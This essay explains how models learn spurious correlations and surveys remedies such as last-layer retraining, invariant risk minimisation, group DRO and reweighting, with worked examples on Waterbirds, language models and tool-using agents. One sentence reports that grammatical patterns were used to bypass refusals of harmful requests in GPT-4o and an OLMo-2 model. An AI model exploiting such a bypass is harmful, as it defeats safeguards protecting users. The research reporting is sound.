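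Log loss's heavy penalty on confident errors therefore helps here, provided there are enough contradicting examples. The theorem about XOR assumes there are too few. Barsbey and colleagues tracked the share of the loss that came from contradicting examples, and found that its peak during training strongly predicted accuracy on the unbiased test. They concede that this is far from a complete explanation, and a correlation across training runs doesn't rule out other effects of large steps.

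### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Standard training gave an average accuracy of about 97 per cent, but the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, called the worst-group accuracy, was only 60 per cent.

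In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed that the network had learned both the bird and the background, although the obvious interpretation was that it had learned only the background. They kept every layer of a trained network except the last, then fitted a new last layer to a small set of images in which the four groups were equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy from about 75 per cent in their own baseline to about 93 per cent.

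The retrained network belongs to the same family as the original, so the family already contained a much better classifier. The XOR simulations suggest why retraining only the last layer can work, since the units for the rule and the shortcut formed separate groups. LaBonte and Muthukumar regard this as support for the method. But in the extreme case that their theorem covers, the network has barely begun to learn XOR, so its units would give a new last layer little information about XOR.

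Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured the order of learning directly. They gave a network separate images of the birds and the backgrounds at intervals during training. For landbirds on land, the largest group, the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. They also prove, for a simplified model of very wide networks, that the spurious feature leads early in training if

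(2α − 1) × strength of the spurious feature > strength of the core feature,

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. With α = 0.95, the background leads if it is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird.

Their remedy changes the training set but not the training method. They first train a network that concentrates on the easiest images and so learns mostly from the background. A second network then learns what the first does not capture. The two networks' losses measure how hard the background and the bird are in each image, and an algorithm uses these scores to select images. Standard training on a selected 10 per cent of the images improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 per cent over standard training on all of them. The selection does not require background labels. The improvement with less data is strong evidence that the mix of examples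 matters more here than their number.

In Waterbirds, however, a network that uses the background can fit better than one that ignores it. A perfect bird expert would gain nothing from the background, but a network trained on a few thousand images is often unsure. Suppose a blurred bird looks three times as likely to be a landbird as a waterbird, and it appears on water. Waterbirds are 19 times as likely as landbirds to appear there in the training distribution, so if the two kinds are equally common, the correct probability of a waterbird is 86 per cent. Using the background in this way lowers the network's average log loss.

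### When better scores mean worse failures

If spurious features improve accuracy in training conditions, the most accurate models there should sometimes do worse than others elsewhere. But in most earlier comparisons of many models, those that did better on data like their training data usually did better on new kinds of data too, which suggested that the two rarely conflict in practice.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*) think those comparisons missed the conflict because the models being compared were too similar. They started with ten networks trained to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of each network with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a penalty that made them rely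 on different features.

Among models from the same starting network, accuracy on images from an unfamiliar source first rose and then fell as accuracy on familiar ones increased. The decline was not visible when Teney and colleagues plotted only the fully trained models from all ten networks together. They also found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. The patterns were clearer for some starting networks than for others, and some patterns appeared only on close inspection.

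They call the cause "misspecification", by which they mean a conflict between the training objective and performance on new data. A model that is well specified in the usual statistical sense can also have this conflict, as the forecasts based on the shop's awning did.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) introduce OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for examples on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions do worse. They found large subsets of such examples in several widely used benchmarks, some with more than half of the test examples. Average accuracy over the whole test set had hidden these subsets, because the same models did better on the remaining examples by enough to compensate.

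A search over subsets can produce such a pattern from noise, so the pattern is convincing only if it also appears in models that weren't used in the search. Even then, the result shows only that high average accuracy on a mixed test set is poor evidence that a model doesn't rely on spurious features. It does not show that accurate models are worse overall.

### Language models

Language models also learn mainly by maximum likelihood. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied one spurious correlation that these models can learn. Questions on a given subject often share a grammatical pattern, so a model may associate the pattern with the subject. It may then answer a nonsense question such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", because the words follow the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

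In experiments with synthetic training data, this association made OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters worse at answering questions about entities. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. They could use grammatical patterns to bypass refusals of harmful requests in GPT-4o and one OLMo-2 model.

The effect therefore persisted across a thirteenfold increase in size, though all of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026. The commercial models are also weak evidence about maximum likelihood in particular, since their developers train them further with human feedback and other methods.

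### A similar failure without a likelihood objective

Reinforcement learning is a better test of whether maximising likelihood is the cause, because the agent isn't trained to maximise the probability of a correct output given in advance. It tries various actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, they added a cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cues did not affect whether a search was necessary.

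They then gave the trained agents mathematics problems with and without the cue. The problems came from DeepMath, which was also the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a separate set of school problems. The table shows how often the agents searched the web.

| Cue in training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
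| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Adding a cue to the test problems raised the search rate by less than 2 percentage points in agents trained without one. The cue-trained agents had learned to search when they saw the cue, even where a search was useless.

A policy of searching whenever the cue appeared received the same reward in training as one of searching for factual questions, because the cue never came with a mathematics problem. Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably one cue, the instruction about tags, accompanied factual questions. At 80 per cent, it still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70 per cent it had no effect. An unnecessary search does not lower the reward if the agent ignores the results and answers correctly, so even the examples that contradicted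 the cue may have done little to discourage searching.

Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each use it judged unnecessary. Cue-driven searches fell to almost zero, without any general loss of accuracy.

They also report that cues associated with programming did not make agents run unnecessary code on factual questions when those cues had appeared with the mathematics problems. The agents improved greatly at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent can form a spurious association with a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. This hypothesis is reasonable but rests on one contrast between two tasks. Each experiment used a single random seed and only 30 training steps, so the apparent threshold between 70 and 80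 per cent is also uncertain.

The experiment shows that this kind of failure can arise even when the last stage of training does not maximise a likelihood. It does not rule out likelihood as a cause, because Qwen had first learned by predicting text. That earlier learning probably contributed, since programming cues added to factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, far less than cues that sounded like web searches. The training algorithm also raises the log probability of answers that score above average, so its individual steps resemble maximum likelihood on the agent's own best attempts.

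### Dividing the blame

Misspecification in the strict sense explains fewer of these failures than the other causes do. Four units can compute XOR, and retraining the last layer found a far better Waterbirds classifier within the original model family, so neither case needed a larger network. Ge and colleagues are therefore right that scale weakens the original objection to maximum likelihood, which is that no setting of the parameters is correct. But a larger network still lacks inputs that were never recorded, such as the temperature in the drinks example.

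The objective is responsible for a model's reliance on a spurious feature when that feature helps resolve doubt left by the core features. The awning, the surgeons' ink and the water behind a blurred bird all carry real information in the training distribution, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would use them, under squared error as well as log loss. The problem comes from judging a model by its average performance on one distribution. Maximum likelihood shares this problem with most other training methods, including the reward that Yang and colleagues first used.

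The failure comes from the optimiser when a core feature would be enough but the network learns something else. The XOR theorem is the clearest case, because the right rule has the lower loss and the network has the capacity to represent it. The experiments with learning rates show that the same thing can happen outside the theorem's assumptions. There is also a range of near ties, where the true rule is only slightly better on the objective. When only one example in a thousand contradicts a shortcut, the true rule is better by 0.008 nats. With a difference that small, it seems arbitrary whether to attribute the failure to the optimiser or to the objective.

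The remedy depends on whether the optimiser or the objective causes the reliance on a spurious feature. If it is the optimiser, a larger step size or longer training may reduce the reliance without lowering accuracy in familiar conditions. But if the objective is the cause, the better model for new conditions will score worse on held-out data from the familiar ones, and an analyst who selects models by that score will reject it.

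## Training for several worlds instead of one

When data come from several places or periods, analysts usually pool them before fitting a model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that pooling discards evidence. If a correlation is stronger in one dataset than in another, the difference is a sign that the correlation is unstable, and shuffling the datasets together hides that difference. The paper keeps the datasets separate and calls each one an environment, meaning a training distribution collected under its own circumstances.

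### Two towns with different newspapers

Suppose the analyst of electricity use has the same number of records from each of two towns. The temperature X has the same distribution in both towns, and electricity use Y depends on it in the same way, Y = X + 0.5(X² − 1) + noise. The analyst again fits a model that is linear in X and the newspaper coverage S, so it omits the quadratic term 0.5(X² − 1). Coverage has a correlation of 0.9 with that term in the first town and 0.7 in the second.

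If the correlation is ρ and the model gives coverage a coefficient of c, the error beyond noise is

0.5 + c² − √2·ρ·c.

The best coefficient is ρ/√2, which is 0.64 in the first town and 0.49 in the second. Three training criteria treat this disagreement differently.

- Pooled maximum likelihood minimises the average error and settles on 0.57.
- The worst-case criterion minimises the larger of the two errors. For any positive coefficient the error is larger in the second town, so this criterion picks that town's best value, 0.49.
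- The invariance criterion requires coefficients that are best in both towns at once. No coefficient on coverage meets this requirement, so the model must drop coverage and use the temperature alone.

| Criterion | Coefficient of S | Error, first town | Error, second town | Error in a new town where coverage ignores the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled likelihood | 0.57 | 0.100 | 0.260 | 0.820 |
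| Worst case | 0.49 | 0.115 | 0.255 | 0.745 |
| Invariance | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The worst-case criterion hardly changes the fit, because coverage is a good proxy in both towns. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a worst-case solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Here that average puts all its weight on the second town. If the records included a third town where coverage was unrelated to the curve, the worst-case criterion would drop coverage too. The worst-case criterion requires data in which the proxy has already failed, whereas the invariance criterion extrapolates from the modest difference between 0.9 and 0.7. That extrapolation makes the error in the first town five times as large.

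### Testing every set of inputs

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns the idea into a statistical test called invariant causal prediction. The method assumes that some set of inputs determines the outcome through the same equation in every environment, apart from noise that is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of the outcome form such a set if the changes between environments never affect the outcome directly and no hidden variable interferes. The usual linear version has three steps.

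1. For every possible set of inputs, regress the outcome on that set and test whether the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every remaining set.

The method's guarantee is easy to prove. The answer can include a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set, so with a 5 per cent test, the answer contains only true causes at least 95 per cent of the time. The analyst does not need to know what changed between the environments. But if there is only one environment, the empty set passes the test and the method identifies no causes. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with the number of inputs, reaching about a million for 20 inputs.

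With enough data from the two towns, the test rejects both sets that include coverage. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.64 and 0.49 requires roughly 1,300 independent days from each town, if the rest of the coverage is Gaussian noise. Temperature alone passes. The empty set also passes, because electricity use has the same distribution in both towns. Since temperature is not in every set that passes, the method identifies no causes.

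Towns with different climates would normally help, since they would rule out the empty set. But suppose the second town's average temperature is 1 instead of 0. Because the true relation is curved, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 in the first town and 2 in the second. Temperature alone now fails the test as well, so the method again identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues expect wrong models to commonly produce this result, which is uninformative but not misleading. They also prove that, under further assumptions, if a wrong set does pass, the answer will with high probability still contain only direct or indirect causes of the outcome.

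If the analyst adds X² to the inputs, the method correctly returns X and X². Maximum likelihood on the pooled data would then leave out coverage too, so in this example the invariance test adds little once the model is right.

### Learning an invariant representation

Testing sets of inputs makes little sense for photographs, where the inputs are pixels and no single pixel causes the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead looks for a representation, a function Φ that turns the raw input into useful features. It chooses Φ and a predictor w to

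minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), with w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition is hard to impose because each environment has its own minimisation inside the main one. The practical version trains a single predictor f and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²].

The slope is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss. With half the squared error as the loss, the pooled fit has a slope of −0.04 in the first town and 0.04 in the second. Its predictions should be slightly larger in the first town and slightly smaller in the second, so no single scale is best for both. As λ grows, the coefficient on coverage falls from 0.57 to 0.52 at λ = 10, 0.28 at λ = 100 and 0.05 at λ = 1,000. Someone has to choose λ, and choosing it by the loss on held-out data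 from these two towns would always give zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues also apply IRM where the model is correct. In their simplest example, X₁ causes Y with noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. When σ² is 10, the best linear prediction gives X₁, the cause, a coefficient of 1/11 and X₂, the effect, 10/11. This prediction is very accurate until somebody intervenes on X₂. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient for every σ². Invariant causal prediction would reject that regression because the residual variance changes with σ², while IRM requires only that the average outcome for given features stay the same.

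In another experiment, they gave images of handwritten digits the label 0 if the digit was below 5 and 1 otherwise, then flipped a quarter of the labels. They coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
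|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network was trained without any indication that colour was the problem, yet it scored within about 6 points of a network that received no colour information. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight here too. The environments also differ only in colour, which makes this about as favourable a test as one could design.

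IRM can fail when the model is wrong, as the test on sets of inputs can. Suppose Y = X² and X is normally distributed around zero, with a different variance in each environment. The only invariant linear rule is then to predict zero everywhere, even though X is the only cause of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend using a weaker penalty when the model has too little capacity, which makes IRM more like ordinary training.

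### When unstable features cancel out

The case with one proxy and two towns is easy. But suppose the analyst also has data on radio coverage, whose correlation with the missing curve is 0.7 in the first town and 0.9 in the second, and that the radio station's choices are connected to the newspaper's only through the weather. Then the sum of the two kinds of coverage has exactly the same relation to the curve in both towns.

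A model that uses the sum satisfies the invariance criterion. Its error is 0.11 in each town, compared with 0.50 for temperature alone, so IRM will choose it. If both editors in a new town ignore the weather, the error rises to 0.74. A third town would expose the problem unless the two correlations also offset each other there.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives the general result. The label is 1 or −1, and there are two groups of Gaussian features. Stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of unstable features to the label changes. The analysis assumes unlimited data and observed inputs that are a linear mixture of these features. A linear version of IRM then recovers the right predictor when there are more environments than unstable features. When there are as many environments as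 unstable features, or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features. In that case, a predictor that uses only unstable features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

This objection is serious because complex data such as images probably have far more unstable features than any analyst has environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee already required a number of environments that grows with the number of inputs, although two were enough in their image experiment. These results are consistent if the number of environments needed depends on how many features vary independently. Colour was the only unstable feature in the experiment, so there were more environments than unstable features.

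For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor very nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training distribution. But in sufficiently different environments, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model for nearly all inputs. The objective therefore fails to rule this predictor out, though the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent would find it.

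### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the worst-case criterion to groups within a dataset:

minimise over the parameters the largest average loss of any group.

Each group is usually one combination of the label and a suspected spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The group of waterbirds on land supplies the cases that were missing from the two towns. Defining groups this way also limits the worlds to mixtures of existing groups, which excludes many of the implausible worlds in a ball around the training distribution.

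Minimising the loss of the worst group, as group DRO does, can be useless with a large network. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a network with almost no average training loss also has almost none in the worst group, so both criteria are met and training stops. The network can still do badly on new members of a small group because it memorised the old ones. An unusually strong penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, prevented the perfect fit. Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

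The method also needs a group label for every training example, which may be expensive to collect or too private to ask for. If the available groups do not match the spurious feature, reweighting them may achieve nothing. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a yes-or-no spurious feature and two groups of equal size.

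| Group | Feature equals label when the feature is 0 | Feature equals label when the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 50% |

Giving more weight to group B weakens the association among examples where the feature is 1 and strengthens it where the feature is 0. If each value of the feature makes up half of each group, the feature agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time however the groups are weighted. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the weights vary between examples within a group. They report that this worked better than ordinary training and group DRO at recognising facial attributes, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting toxic comments.

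### Removing dependence among the inputs

Decorrelated weighting, the method of Kuang and colleagues, requires neither several environments nor group labels. A proxy earns its coefficient by varying together with a term that the model omits. If the inputs were independent of one another, the proxy would get a coefficient of zero even though the term was still missing. The method therefore chooses a weight Wᵢ for each observation, along with the coefficients β, to

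minimise Σᵢ Wᵢ(Yᵢ − Xᵢβ)²,

while keeping the weighted covariances between the inputs close to zero. Further limits keep the coefficients small and the weights from varying too much. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the coefficients.

Suppose the shop's records had included the temperature, and the awning was out on 90 per cent of warm days and 10 per cent of cool ones. To make the awning and the temperature independent, we would have to weight each warm day without the awning and each cool day with it nine times as heavily as the other days. A thousand days weighted like this give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, and the number falls further as the dependence gets stronger.

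Nobody at the shop actually recorded the temperature, so the method cannot separate it from the awning. Kuang and colleagues assume that the data contain every feature with a stable effect and that the model may omit only curves and products of those features. Even with only those omissions, the simplest version of the method can fail, because it removes only linear correlation. In the electricity example, temperature and coverage are already uncorrelated, so equal weights satisfy the covariance condition and coverage can keep its coefficient of 0.57.

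Kuang and colleagues say that the analyst can include higher powers of the inputs in the condition. They also report that the simple version reduced correlation with the omitted terms in their experiments. Removing the correlation between coverage and X² would work here, but an analyst who thinks of X² can add it to the model. The method is more useful when there are too many possible curves and products to include them all.

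### Comparisons with ordinary training

The specialised methods looked much less promising when compared with well-tuned ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed with nine algorithms and seven datasets, each dataset drawn from several environments. Both had helped to develop IRM, so they had no obvious reason to favour ordinary training. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched or beat the best results across all seven datasets. They also argued that a method for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing between trained models. With the two towns, for example, choosing λ by the score on familiar data would turn the method off.

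That comparison is now six years old, but later evidence fits it fairly well. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM on natural distribution shifts in 2021. In the same year, Dranker and colleagues found that IRM helped little in judging whether one sentence follows from another when they used genres of text as environments. It did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

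Grunenwald and colleagues followed this second approach. They inserted shortcuts into book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, or selected texts in which a shortcut was common. Two of the three kinds of shortcut agreed with the label in 70 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and never in the test. For the third kind, a hidden cause influenced both the label and the shortcut. In all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRM did better than ordinary training on the reversed data and worse on familiar data. The table gives three of these combinations, including the largest and smallest gains and the largest loss.

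| Task and source of the shortcut | Familiar data: ordinary | Familiar data: IRM | Reversed shortcut: ordinary | Reversed shortcut: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, word chosen by label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Film genre, hidden common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| News topic, hidden common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

They also used the natural correlation between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99 per cent of cases in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other, and never in the test data. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43 per cent with ordinary training and 79 per cent with IRM. Results varied a lot between pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8 to 47 per cent, still worse than guessing.

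The benefit was smaller when the shortcut itself carried some meaning. In film reviews with actors' names inserted, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57 to 67 per cent when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 76 to 72 per cent on the original reviews.

These results are good evidence that IRM can remove one shortcut whose strength differs between two environments. They do not conflict with Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, because there were again two environments and one deliberately varied feature. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary practice. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, and in several tests they corrupted 20 or 25 per cent of the labels, which makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. Most importantly, they built the environments to expose a shortcut they already knew about, whereas an analyst with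 records from two hospitals has to hope that the hospitals differ in a way that exposes the shortcut.

### The price of dropping a proxy

An unstable feature still helps wherever its correlation holds, so a model that discards it will be less accurate there. In the coloured-digit test, IRM was about 17 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training in the training environments and about 50 points more accurate in the reversed one. Its average accuracy would be higher only if more than a quarter of future images came from the reversed environment.

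In the original electricity example, where the correlation is 0.8, using coverage raises the error as much if the correlation vanishes as it lowers the error if the correlation lasts. An analyst who cares about average error should therefore drop coverage only if the correlation is more likely to vanish than to last.

Reducing the coefficient on coverage is better than either keeping it unchanged or dropping coverage altogether. The best coefficient is the old one multiplied by the probability that the correlation survives. With a 25 per cent chance that it vanishes, the expected error is 0.34 if the analyst keeps the coefficient at 0.57, 0.50 if the analyst drops coverage, and 0.32 if the analyst reduces the coefficient to 0.42. The invariance criterion doesn't take these probabilities or errors into account. Under it, the analyst would drop coverage only because it improved predictions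 more in one town than in the other, even though the improvement was large in both.

The argument for giving up some average accuracy is strongest when nobody can estimate that probability, or when the average is the wrong thing to care about. Errors from a failed proxy tend to fall on the same people, such as patients whose disease looks unlike the majority's, and a good average score doesn't help them. Sometimes the loss in accuracy is also close to zero. The pneumonia network had learned where three particular hospitals place a metal token on their X-rays, which is of no use at a fourth hospital.

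How soon the user learns about mistakes also matters. A shop owner who forecasts tomorrow's sales from the awning finds out within days that the forecasts have gone wrong and can refit the model, so I would keep the awning as a predictor there. A doctor may not learn for years, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong, and in the meantime the network will make the same mistake many times.
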